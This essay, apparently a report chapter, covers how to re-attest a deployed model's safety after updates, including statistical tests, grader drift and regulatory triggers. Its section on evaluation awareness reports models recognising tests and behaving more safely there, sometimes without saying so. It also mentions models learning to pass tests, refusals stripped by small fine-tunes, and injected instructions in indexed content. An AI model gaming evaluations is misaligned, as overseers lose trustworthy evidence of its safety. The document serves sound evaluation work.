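The 14 leaks in 2,000 attempts in June were not significantly more than the six in March, but that does not show that the assistant is as safe as before. A significance test keeps the assumption that nothing has changed unless the data are strong evidence against it, and small samples rarely provide such evidence. With only 100 attempts on each date, the test would miss a rise in the leak rate from 0.3% to 3% more than nine times in ten.

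Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss, and approves the update only if the data rule out a larger one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this rule with the more common practice of approving any update that shows no detectable harm. Let D be the measured increase in the failure rate, σ its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) and ε the margin. At the 5% level, the rules are:

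- No detected harm: approve if D − 1.645σ ≤ ε
- Non-inferiority: approve if D + 1.645σ ≤ ε

In June, D was 0.4 percentage points and σ was about 0.22, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.77 points. With a margin of 0.3 points, the update passes the rule of no detected harm because the increase might be as small as 0.03, but it fails the non-inferiority test because the increase might be as large as 0.77.

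The gap between the rules widens when an evaluator checks several groups of users separately. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that slightly exceeded the margin for one group out of 32, with 512 test cases per group. The update passed the rule of no detected harm in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. With a single group, the figures were 93% and 2.9%. The first rule gets worse with more groups because the usual correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence of harm from each one. A non-inferiority test needs no such correction if the update must pass in every group.

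In the paper's experiments on a public dataset of digits, the non-inferiority test was so strict that it rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy. There was too little data to rule out a loss. The retailer would face the same problem if it tested English and Portuguese separately with a few hundred attempts each.

### A margin fixed in advance

The margin is meaningful only if someone writes it down before the test. Otherwise, the retailer could see the June result, then announce a margin of 0.8 percentage points and pass. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports a study of whether models stay accurate when someone challenges their answers. The researchers fixed a margin of five percentage points before the runs. One system passed because its change in accuracy lay between −1.5 and +6.1 points, while the base model failed with a change between −28.8 and −13.5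 points.

There is no formula for the right margin. Chishti and colleagues chose their pass thresholds by intuition and list better calibration as an open problem. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that the organisation relying on a system has to justify its tolerance based on the consequences of failure. It also recommends three verdicts: supported, defeated and unresolved.

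The retailer's attestation already contains a limit of 1%, which the evaluator can test without comparing versions. For 2,000 independent attempts and 95% confidence in either direction, the verdicts are:

| Successful attempts out of 2,000 | Verdict on "fewer than 1% succeed" |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Supported |
| 13 to 28 | Unresolved |
| 29 or more | Defeated |

The six leaks in March supported the claim, but the 14 in June leave it unresolved. The evaluator cannot sign the statement based on the June data, even though the June result did not differ significantly from the March result. If the true rate is now 0.7%, the evaluator would need about 6,100 new attempts to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1%.

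Those attempts should be new, because an engineer who keeps adjusting the system prompt and rerunning the same 2,000 attempts will eventually get a pass by luck. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3%. An evaluator who wants to keep adding attempts until the answer is clear can instead plan a betting test like those used for live monitoring, which allows for checking the data repeatedly.

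### How many attempts do rare failures need?

A test without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible, which is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 attempts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If the evaluator makes only 200 attempts and sees no failures, that limit rises to 1.5%.

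Comparing two low rates takes many more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, the evaluator needs this many attempts per version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

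To detect a doubling in a failure rate of 1% or less, the evaluator needs to see about 23 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one, however many attempts that takes. The retailer's 2,000 attempts were unlikely to reveal a doubling from 0.3%.

Non-inferiority tests also need many attempts. If the leak rate stays at 0.3%, the evaluator needs about 4,100 attempts per version for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 0.3 percentage points, and about 37,000 for the same chance of ruling out an increase of 0.1. A large test in June cannot fully make up for a small one in March, because the March rate is uncertain by about 0.2 points. An evaluator who expects to compare later versions with the attested one should therefore run extra attempts on the day of the attestation.

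All these figures assume independent attempts. Three thousand rewordings of one trick are closer to a single attempt than to 3,000, because they may all fail for the same reason. Running each prompt only once can also miss failures, since a prompt that extracts an address 5% of the time will look harmless in 19 out of 20 single runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models looked uniformly safe when testers ran each prompt once or a few times, but repeated runs exposed occasional failures. A good test needs many different prompts and several runs of the riskiest ones.

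### Comparing versions prompt by prompt

The evaluator can detect smaller differences with the same number of attempts by giving both versions identical prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt on which the two versions agree. Let b be the number of prompts that only the new version fails and c the number that only the old version fails. If the new version is no worse, each disagreement has at most an even chance of being a failure by the new version, so b should be about half of b + c or less.

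Suppose four of the 2,000 prompts extracted an address on both dates, two did so only in March and ten only in June. The totals are still six and 14. If the model had not changed, each of the 12 prompts that succeeded on only one date would be equally likely to have done so in either month. The probability of ten or more succeeding in June would then be 1.9%, so the evaluator would report a loss. If no prompt had succeeded on both dates, six would have succeeded only in March and 14 only in June, and the probability would be 5.8%. Pairing helps only when the same prompts tend to extract an address each time.

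With this method, Kübler and colleagues could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. They also recommend removing questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, and cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. Removing such questions is riskier for safety tests, because the new version may answer a request that the old version always refused. The retailer should therefore keep some easy prompts.

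### From a cheap alarm to a full evaluation

Few operators have the resources to run 20,000 attempts after every alarm. They can start with small tests and run larger ones only if serious doubt remains.

| Stage | Work | What a clean result makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change detector | A few dozen very short requests | A replaced model or substantially altered weights | Faults that affect few requests or only later tokens |
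| Fixed safety prompts | About 300 attempts | A collapse, such as a leak rate of 3% | A rise to 1% |
| Targeted evaluation | At least 2,000 attempts on one property | A leak rate above 1% under similar attacks | Failures of other properties, or in other languages |
| Full re-attestation | Every attested property, with fresh prompts and current attacks | A breach of any limit in the new attestation | Failures that nobody thought to test |

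Suppose the retailer runs 300 fixed attempts and investigates if four or more succeed. At the March rate of 0.3%, it would get a false alarm about 1% of the time. It would detect a rise to 3% in 98% of cases, but a rise to 1% in only 35%. A test of this size would catch the large drops in refusals that Kadadekar found in some 4-bit models, but would miss most smaller ones. If the retailer already knows that someone has changed the model, a clean result alone should therefore not be enough to renew the attestation.

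*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) says such a set should contain the most important everyday cases and past failures. Software runs the set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval method changes, or after a major update to the documents. The tests check for weakened refusals and new leaks but do not flag harmless changes in wording. *RADE* adds a second set of fresh prompts, because a fixed set cannot reveal problems with new kinds of customer requests.

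The prompts have to test safety directly because, as *SPQR* (2025) found, harmless fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour without reducing quality, just as quantisation can. Chishti and colleagues sort their prompts into risk categories so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another, and block an update if any category misses its threshold. Their trial was small, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. With so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain the difference equally well.

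If an update fails at any stage, the safest response is to keep the old version, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The retailer can do this because it has a copy of the weights. A company that rents its model can do so only until the provider retires the old version.

### Can a short test stand in for a long one?

Several organisations publish safety test sets that an operator could reuse. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists Simple Safety Tests, a quick check with 100 obviously unsafe prompts, and larger sets such as AIR-Bench (5,694 prompts) and SALAD-Bench (21,318). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also standardises how testers run and grade the attacks, because a difference in procedure can look like a difference in safety.

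Short versions of safety benchmarks can rank models well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive method from school testing that picks each question based on earlier answers. On AIR-Bench, six questions per model produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all 5,694 questions. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 questions, was much harder to shorten. The adaptive method had not reached a correlation of 0.9 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556.

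These results do not show that six questions are enough to check an update. The researchers ranked dozens of models that differed widely, whereas two versions of one model may be almost equally safe. AIR-Bench also covers 314 categories of risk, so six questions would probably include none about customers' addresses. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests and still follow hidden instructions.

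Their method does suggest how to build a more sensitive test. In their model, the information from a question is

I = a² × P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a safe answer and a measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. A question that the model answers safely half the time gives more than 80 times as much information as one with a 99.7% chance of a safe answer, if a is the same. Border inputs detect small changes for a similar reason.

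The evaluator could therefore keep a set of unusually difficult attempts, of which perhaps one in ten succeeded in March. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 200 attempts per version, compared with 7,800 for ordinary attempts. The result would be an early warning, not an estimate of the attested rate. It could also be unreliable if the set were too small. When *SafetyFlow* (2025) selected prompts by difficulty, smaller sets exaggerated the differences between models and gave unstable results.

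### Prompts that leak and models that recognise tests

A repeated test loses value if its prompts, or descriptions of them, reach the developer's training data, because a model can then learn to handle the test without becoming safer elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on invented documents about how evaluations work was enough to raise their scores on safety benchmarks. The models never mentioned that they were being evaluated, so a search of their written reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

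Models can also recognise a test they have never seen. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that leading models distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, and that models that mention being tested without being prompted to tend to refuse more and score higher on safety.

Evidence that this recognition causes the safer behaviour is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Aranguri and Bloom found that recognising a test raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the harder problem of models that recognise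 a test without mentioning it. Experiments on stated awareness could miss this recognition.

The main danger in comparing versions is that they may differ in how well they recognize tests. If the June model is better at spotting the evaluator's attempts, its score could improve while it leaks more addresses to real customers. The private, regularly replaced prompts that Ristea and Mavroudis suggest can reduce this risk, especially if they resemble customers' messages. If the model does much better on the old prompts than on equally difficult new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

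### When the grader changes

A new version of the model that grades the replies can distort a comparison in several ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were different from the old version's. It still wrote a specific, sensible assessment of each proposal, so someone who read a few of them would have noticed nothing wrong.

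The remedy depends on what has changed:

| Change in the grader | Remedy |
|---|---|
| All scores move up or down by a similar amount | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| The grader puts items in a different order | Grade the old items again |
| Nearly every item gets the same score | Do not use the new grader |

Zhang and Yang propose testing the new grader on about 200 gradings before relying on it, to identify which of these has happened. The test items should come from the same field as the work it will grade, since the Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell good computer code from bad. None of their experiments involved safety.

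A simpler safeguard is for the retailer to save the assistant's replies from 1 March and have the new grader mark them together with the June replies. If it finds 13 leaks among the March replies instead of six, most of the apparent increase in June came from the change of grader.

Li's monitor has the grader re-mark replies with known human grades, and it also uses a rule to decide what caused an alarm. The rule attributes a product alarm to the grader if the grader's alarm sounds before it or soon after it. After a real change to a grader's instructions, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs. It cannot identify cases where both the grader and the product have changed, so the retailer should grade the replies again with a corrected grader before dismissing the alarm.

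A grader can also become less accurate without any update. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed grader that agrees less with people because the cases it grades have changed. For example, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. Some of these models answered harmful requests with a single meaningless letter, and the grader marked many of these answers as unsafe. Human graders should therefore read a sample of replies from every new version, including some that the automatic grader passed.

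### Which evidence survives an update?

An update does not make the whole evaluation worthless. Reynolds argues that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, reference answers, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but need new evidence about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. Applied to the retailer, the advice looks like this:

| Evidence from 1 March | Use after a model update |
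|---|---|
| Definition of a leak and rules for scoring | Reuse |
| The 2,000 prompts | Reuse if they have not leaked, and add fresh ones |
| Human grades for checking the grader | Reuse, and add grades for new kinds of reply |
| The assistant's replies | Keep as a baseline for comparison |
| The finding of six leaks in 2,000 | Gather again |
| Tests of a safety classifier whose file is unchanged | Repeat with the new model's replies |

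The classifier needs a new test because its success can depend on the model. Reynolds gives the example of lawyers who catch 90% of the errors in drafts from several AI systems. If one system mostly invents citations and another mostly omits relevant cases, the lawyers may catch far more errors from the first. Similarly, a classifier that blocked 90% of the old model's leaks might miss many of the new model's leaks if the new model writes addresses in a different format.

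Evidence about a training method also does not transfer reliably from one training run to another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model five times, changing only the random seed. After four rounds of training, the resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 harmful test requests. A developer who retrains a model with the same data and settings therefore still has to test the result.

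In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes software that tracks these dependencies. It ties each safety result to a file's hash and applies a rule when someone transforms the file. For example, a dataset may carry the statement that it contains no personal information. After someone trains a model on the dataset, the software replaces that yes-or-no statement with a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data. The rule determines what kind of evidence the new file needs, but somebody still has to run the attacks and measure the score.

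Developers can also argue for a new version's safety by comparing it with the previous one. Lee and colleagues describe safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) that claim a system is no worse than an existing one. This claim can be true even if the new version has the same faults as the old one. If both versions leak the same six customers' addresses, a comparison finds no decline in safety, but those addresses are still exposed.

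Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the retailer compares each update with the version before it and allows the leak rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points. After seven updates, the rate could rise from 0.3% to the attested limit of 1% without failing a comparison. *TAME* (2026) reports a related effect in software that repeatedly edits its own prompt. After 50 decisions on whether to accept an edit, average performance had fallen in five of ten runs when the acceptance rule had no safety margin, and in none when it required a margin of one standard error. As with live data, the retailer needs to keep the March version and its replies as a fixed baseline.

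## Which file changes should trigger re-attestation?

The retailer needs triggers, which are events that require some degree of re-attestation under a rule fixed in advance. Commissioning a new evaluation after every changed file would mean constant testing, but if the retailer never commissioned one, it would soon be relying on results for a different assistant. The rule could make every changed hash a trigger, leave someone to judge whether a change is significant, or sort changes into classes agreed between the retailer and the evaluator.

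### Three possible rules

Repeating the whole evaluation after any changed hash requires no judgement, so nobody can argue their way out of testing a risky change. But it creates a lot of work. The retailer updates its help pages every night, so if its manifest included the retrieval index, the evaluator would have to make 2,000 attempts every night, or 730,000 a year. The rule also discourages useful changes. An engineer might put off a security patch to the serving software because it would require as much testing as new weights. Eventually, somebody would start leaving files off the manifest to reduce the workload.

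Leaving the decision to engineers who know the system avoids this overload. They can ignore a corrected typo and spot a dangerous change that nobody thought to list. US aviation guidance also relies on judgement. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* allows a company to reuse previously accepted software development processes if, among other conditions, they have not changed significantly, and the company should support that claim with an analysis.

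The trouble is that the person judging often wants to release the change. Let p be the probability that a change has made the attested claim false, L the cost of the harm if nobody notices, and C the cost of a test that would reveal it. Testing is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L

If a test costs $2,000 and an unnoticed failure would cost $200,000, the retailer should test whenever the probability of that failure, p, exceeds 1%. But customers bear most of the harm from a leaked address. If only a tenth of the cost falls on the retailer, its own threshold is $2,000/$20,000, or 10%, and it will skip tests that its customers would want. The retailer also estimates p itself, and an engineer facing a release deadline has a reason to choose a low estimate.

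An honest judgement can also be wrong. For example, Anthropic tested for weeks without finding the harm caused by its limit on the length of Claude Code's replies.

Agreeing on classes of change in advance settles the decision before anyone has a particular release to defend. It also saves time, because an engineer only has to look up the class. However, the list can cover only changes that its writers foresaw. Suppose the retailer agrees on a list in March, then in August lets the assistant remember earlier conversations. The list would have no class for the file of stored notes about customers. An engineer might also put a change in the wrong class, for example by treating an edit to an agent's SKILL.md file as a documentation change when the model reads that file as instructions.

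A workable rule can combine all three approaches. Whenever a hash changes, someone must classify the change, and the class determines the response. A change that fits no class gets the full evaluation. The retailer can do more testing than the class requires but needs the evaluator's agreement to do less.

### How aviation treats a changed tool

Aircraft manufacturers use software tools to write and check other software. If a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, the manufacturer may have to qualify it, which means showing that it is fit for that use. The standard for this is DO-330, and AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains how it handles tools that a company has qualified before:

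- If the tool is unchanged, the company can reuse the earlier qualification. The version, data, operational requirements and environment must be the same, and the new use must not require a higher level of qualification.
- If only the environment has changed, for example because of a new workstation, the company must show that the conditions in which it tested the tool represent those in which it now uses it. It must also review its earlier checks of the tool in use. It can do this without the tool's developer.
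- If the tool has changed, the company analyses the impact to find out which checks it must repeat.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, interprets the rule for changed environments to mean that the old qualification does not carry over unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. On this reading, a change of any size requires requalification if, and only if, it affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives.

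Under this approach, the attestation would not cover the retailer's replacement processor until the retailer showed that the new processor makes no difference to leaks. This is harder to show for a language model than for most aviation tools, which always give the same output for the same input. Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods fail for AI systems as a whole and applies them only to the documents that govern a system, such as its system prompt. Each document would list the events that end its validity, the maximum interval between reviews, and the person responsible for starting a review.

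According to AdaCore, DO-330 also lets a company qualify some of a tool's functions less strictly than others, but only if a protection mechanism stops the outputs of the less strictly qualified functions from affecting the rest. The retailer's assistant has little protection of this kind, because the system prompt, tool definitions, help pages and customer's message are all in one sequence, and any part of it can affect the model's answer. An engineer who changes only the paragraph about returns therefore cannot assume that answers about addresses will stay the same.

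### Changes approved before anyone makes them

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

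The December 2024 version of the agency's guidance recommends three parts for such a plan: a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays, and its plan allows it to retrain the model on new images from the same types of scanner. When it has a retrained model, it works through these steps:

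1. It checks whether the plan lists the change. If not, the ordinary rules apply, and the company may need a new application.
2. It follows the protocol, including tests with pass marks fixed in advance, on data that it has kept away from training.
3. If the model passes, the company releases it and documents the change.
4. If the model fails, the company records the failure and does not release it. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

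A company that makes a listed change without following the protocol will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan also generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

The FDA wants the list to be short and each change to be specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, support for another make of scanner, and adaptation to a group of patients within the original population. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. By the same standard, the retailer could list "replace the opening hours in the system prompt" but not "make the assistant more helpful".

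The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. Its risk assessment covers each change separately, how the changes affect each other, and their cumulative effect. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan for changes, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any planned changes were made.

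In August 2025 the agency issued a new version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), which keeps the three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also explains when a change still requires a new application. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to introduce such plans. It is less clear how well these plans would suit a chatbot, because most of the plans behind the guidance were for conventional machine learning, which often has a narrow output that a company can score. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess and monitor devices that use generative AI.

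### "Substantial modification" in Europe and California

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. A conformity assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the Act's preamble, changing the operating system or software architecture may affect compliance.

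Much as the FDA does, the Act also allows for planned changes. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, however, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes.

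The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers can check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of safety, since even a small modification can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten training examples.

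California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "substantially modified" and leaves the judgement to developers, but these large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a report. Outsiders can then compare a developer's decisions with its own criteria.

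Neither law would require the retailer to repeat its leak test. Its assistant is probably not high-risk under the EU Act, and the retailer does not develop frontier models. So the retailer has to agree on its own triggers with the evaluator.

### A default response for each artefact

The table below suggests triggers for an operator that runs its own model. It combines the regulatory approaches above with the evidence on which changes alter behaviour, and is not a standard. The lightest of its four responses, "record", means logging the change and its hashes without a test. The other three are a short test of about 300 fixed safety prompts, a targeted evaluation of each property the change could affect, and a full re-attestation.

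| Artefact that changed | Default response | Evidence that would permit a lighter response |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full | Every tensor hash matches the attested one, so only the packaging differs: record |
| Adapter | Full | The evaluator has tested this adapter with these weights at this strength: record |
| Quantised copy | Targeted, in every supported language | The evaluator has tested this exact file with a similar system prompt: short test |
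| Tokeniser | Full | Both versions cut all the test prompts and a large sample of messages into identical tokens: short test |
| Chat template | Targeted | Both versions build identical sequences from saved conversations, and someone has read the changed lines: short test |
| System prompt | Targeted | Only a value changed, such as the opening hours, and the evaluator tested several values: record |
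| Retrieval index | Short test; targeted for a new source of documents | The update stays within agreed limits on source, content and size: record |
| Tool definitions | Targeted; full if a tool can reach new data or take new actions | Only the wording changed, and the tool's code, permissions and outputs are the same: short test |
| Safety classifier | Targeted | The assistant also met the attested limit with the classifier switched off: record |
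| Sampling settings | Targeted | The new value lies within a range that the evaluator tested: record |
| Serving software | Short test under normal traffic | Both versions give identical replies to a large saved set of prompts, using batch-invariant kernels: record |
| Documentation | Record; if the model reads the file, treat it as part of the system prompt | None needed |

The defaults are deliberately strict, and an operator who wants to do less must supply the evidence to justify it. If a change falls under several rows of the table, the strictest response applies. The evaluator should adapt the table to the property being attested. For example, a new order-lookup function matters a great deal for leaks but may not affect whether the assistant gives medical advice.

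The default for serving software is the most debatable. Anthropic's 2025 faults show that a serving error can do serious damage, and a short test could easily miss one that affects few requests. But some companies update their serving code every day, and running a targeted evaluation each time would recreate the overload that the classes were meant to prevent. These companies should combine the short test with continuous monitoring of live replies.

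An operator that rents its model can apply only some of the rows. It should treat a new model name, the retirement of a model or an unexplained alarm from a change detector as a change of weights. Aviation has a precedent for testing without the supplier's help. AdaCore notes that a company can qualify a tool at DO-330's lowest level without any data from the tool's vendor.

### Five changes to the March assistant

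Suppose the retailer and the evaluator agree on this table on 1 March, and engineers then make five changes. The last column gives the true leak rate, which nobody at the retailer can see. The rates are invented.

| Month | Change | Response under the table | True leak rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | An engineer splits the weights file into ten smaller ones | Record, because the tensor hashes match | 0.3% |
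| April | The system prompt tells the assistant to be more forthcoming about deliveries | Targeted | 0.5% |
| May | The order-lookup function starts returning the delivery address | Full, because the tool reaches new data | 0.7% |
| June | An upgrade of the serving software raises the default temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 | Targeted, because the sampling settings changed too | 0.9% |
| July | The system prompt tells the assistant not to ask upset customers for an order number | Targeted | 1.1% |

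Suppose the retailer ignores the table, compares each version only with the one before it, and accepts any rise in the leak rate of up to 0.3 percentage points. Every change passes, because no rise is larger than 0.2 points, but by July the leak rate is above the attested limit of 1%. If the retailer had compared each version with the one from March, the May version would have failed, with a rise of 0.4 points.

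However many updates there are, a comparison with the attested version keeps the total rise within the margin, apart from errors in measurement.

The total rise is also much easier to detect than the individual steps. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.3% to 0.5% in April, the evaluator would need about 15,600 attempts per version. The rise from 0.9% to 1.1% in July would take about 38,800, but the whole rise from 0.3% to 1.1% would take about 1,700. With 2,000 attempts per version, each step would have only a 10% to 17% chance of producing a significant result.

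Thresholds based on edit size have the same problem. Suppose the system prompt has 400 words, and the retailer tests only edits that change more than 5% of them. Twenty edits of eight words each could rewrite 40% of the prompt without triggering a test. The retailer should compare the current manifest with the one from 1 March and classify the whole difference. If an engineer makes an edit and later reverses it, the hashes match again and nothing needs testing.

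Changes can also interact. In April, the instruction to be forthcoming did little harm because the order-lookup function did not return addresses. When the function gained an address field in May, the instruction made that field more dangerous. A test of the new function with the old prompt could have missed this, so the evaluator has to test the complete current assistant. One test of the complete system covers all ten pairs of the five changes. If the evaluator finds a problem, engineers can compare adjacent versions or undo changes one at a time to find the cause.

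Only a new attestation should move the baseline. Similarly, the FDA lets a modified device serve as a basis for comparison only after clearing it in a later application. Small declines could still add up over successive attestations, so the evaluator should also check every new version against the fixed limit of 1%.

### Files that change all the time

The retailer cannot get a new attestation every time it updates its help pages. It can instead ask the evaluator to test the assistant with a varied set of documents and approve limits on later updates. Zietsman similarly suggests re-evaluating retrieval systems when their documents change by more than a set amount. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for updates that software makes automatically.

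For the retailer, an update might stay within the limits if all the pages come from its own staff, an automatic scan finds no customer data, and fewer than 5% of the pages have changed. The size limit is the least important of the three, because a single page can contain an instruction that the model follows. If the retailer starts indexing customer reviews, anyone who writes a review can add text that the model may read. That change in who can write to the index should trigger a targeted evaluation, even if the first batch contains only ten reviews.

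The retailer should still run some tests on a schedule, because small updates can add up. If it ran the 300 fixed prompts every night and investigated whenever four or more succeeded, it would get about five false alarms a year with the leak rate unchanged at 0.3%. Weekly runs would produce fewer than one a year, but a harmful page might go unnoticed for up to a week. The retailer can delete such a page once it finds it.

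A model that keeps learning from its users is harder to repair. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant could gradually learn to give in whenever someone objects. Constant testing might not solve the problem, because the model could also learn to pass the tests.

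One of the Initiative's proposals is a drift bound, which triggers a new evaluation when the model moves too far from its evaluated state. In principle, such a bound can protect an attested limit. Let P₀ and Pₜ be the distributions of whole replies to the evaluator's attempts in March and at a later time t. Total variation is the largest possible difference in the probability of any event, and a leak is one such event, so

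|leak rate at t − leak rate in March| ≤ TV(Pₜ, P₀)

If the true rate in March was 0.3%, keeping the total variation below 0.7 percentage points would guarantee a rate below 1% on those attempts. But whole replies rarely repeat word for word, so nobody could measure total variation that precisely. A cruder measure of distance can still work as a trigger, as long as the operator always measures it from March.

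A simpler solution is to separate learning from serving. The operator trains a copy in the background while customers use a fixed snapshot. When the copy has improved enough, the operator freezes, tests and releases it as the next snapshot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, recommends keeping every updated model versioned and traceable, with evidence that its remaining risk is acceptable. It also warns against releasing an update merely because its average score is better. Snapshots delay improvements but give the evaluator a fixed model to test.

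Some medical devices learn separately at each site. The FDA asks manufacturers to say whether updates will be the same everywhere or adapt to a hospital or patient, and to describe the conditions that justify local changes. If a device's model adapts at each hospital, fifty hospitals could end up with fifty different models, and a test at one would not cover the others.

### Fixes that cannot wait

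Restoring the version from 1 March would not protect the retailer from the attack posted in July, because the attack works on that version too. The retailer has to change something before the evaluator can repeat the 2,000 attempts.

The safest emergency changes remove capabilities. If the retailer switches off the order-lookup function, the assistant can no longer fetch anyone's address, and an engineer can confirm this by checking that the function is unreachable. However, customers lose a useful service for a few days. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant never to reveal addresses is less disruptive, but the retailer would have to test whether it works against the published method. The new line might also make the assistant refuse to confirm customers' own addresses.

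US rules for high-risk medical devices (21 CFR 814.39) contain a limited precedent. A manufacturer can put certain safety improvements into effect before the FDA has approved them, such as a stronger warning on the label or an additional quality check. It must still apply for approval. The retailer and the evaluator could adopt a similar rule, with a deadline for the missing tests:

1. The retailer restricts the assistant at once and saves the old configuration and the logs.
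2. On the same day, it runs the short test and tries the published attack.
3. It tells everyone who relies on the attestation that the attestation is suspended.
4. The evaluator completes a targeted evaluation within a week. If the evaluation fails or misses the deadline, the attestation lapses.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a similar order: make the situation safe, preserve the evidence, find the cause, correct it and test the correction before returning to normal service. A system with reduced functions also needs its own stated limits, because the original tests covered it with all its functions working. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes signed deployment certificates that a certifying authority can suspend or revoke after a serious incident. Customers could then check an attestation's status without waiting for the retailer to announce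 it.

If a faulty update causes the emergency, the best fix is usually to restore the attested version. The retailer has to restore every file, because nobody has tested the March prompt with the May order-lookup function. Once the root hash is 5e70 again, and the serving software, tool code and start-up options also match those of 1 March, the retailer can show without a new test that it is running the attested configuration.

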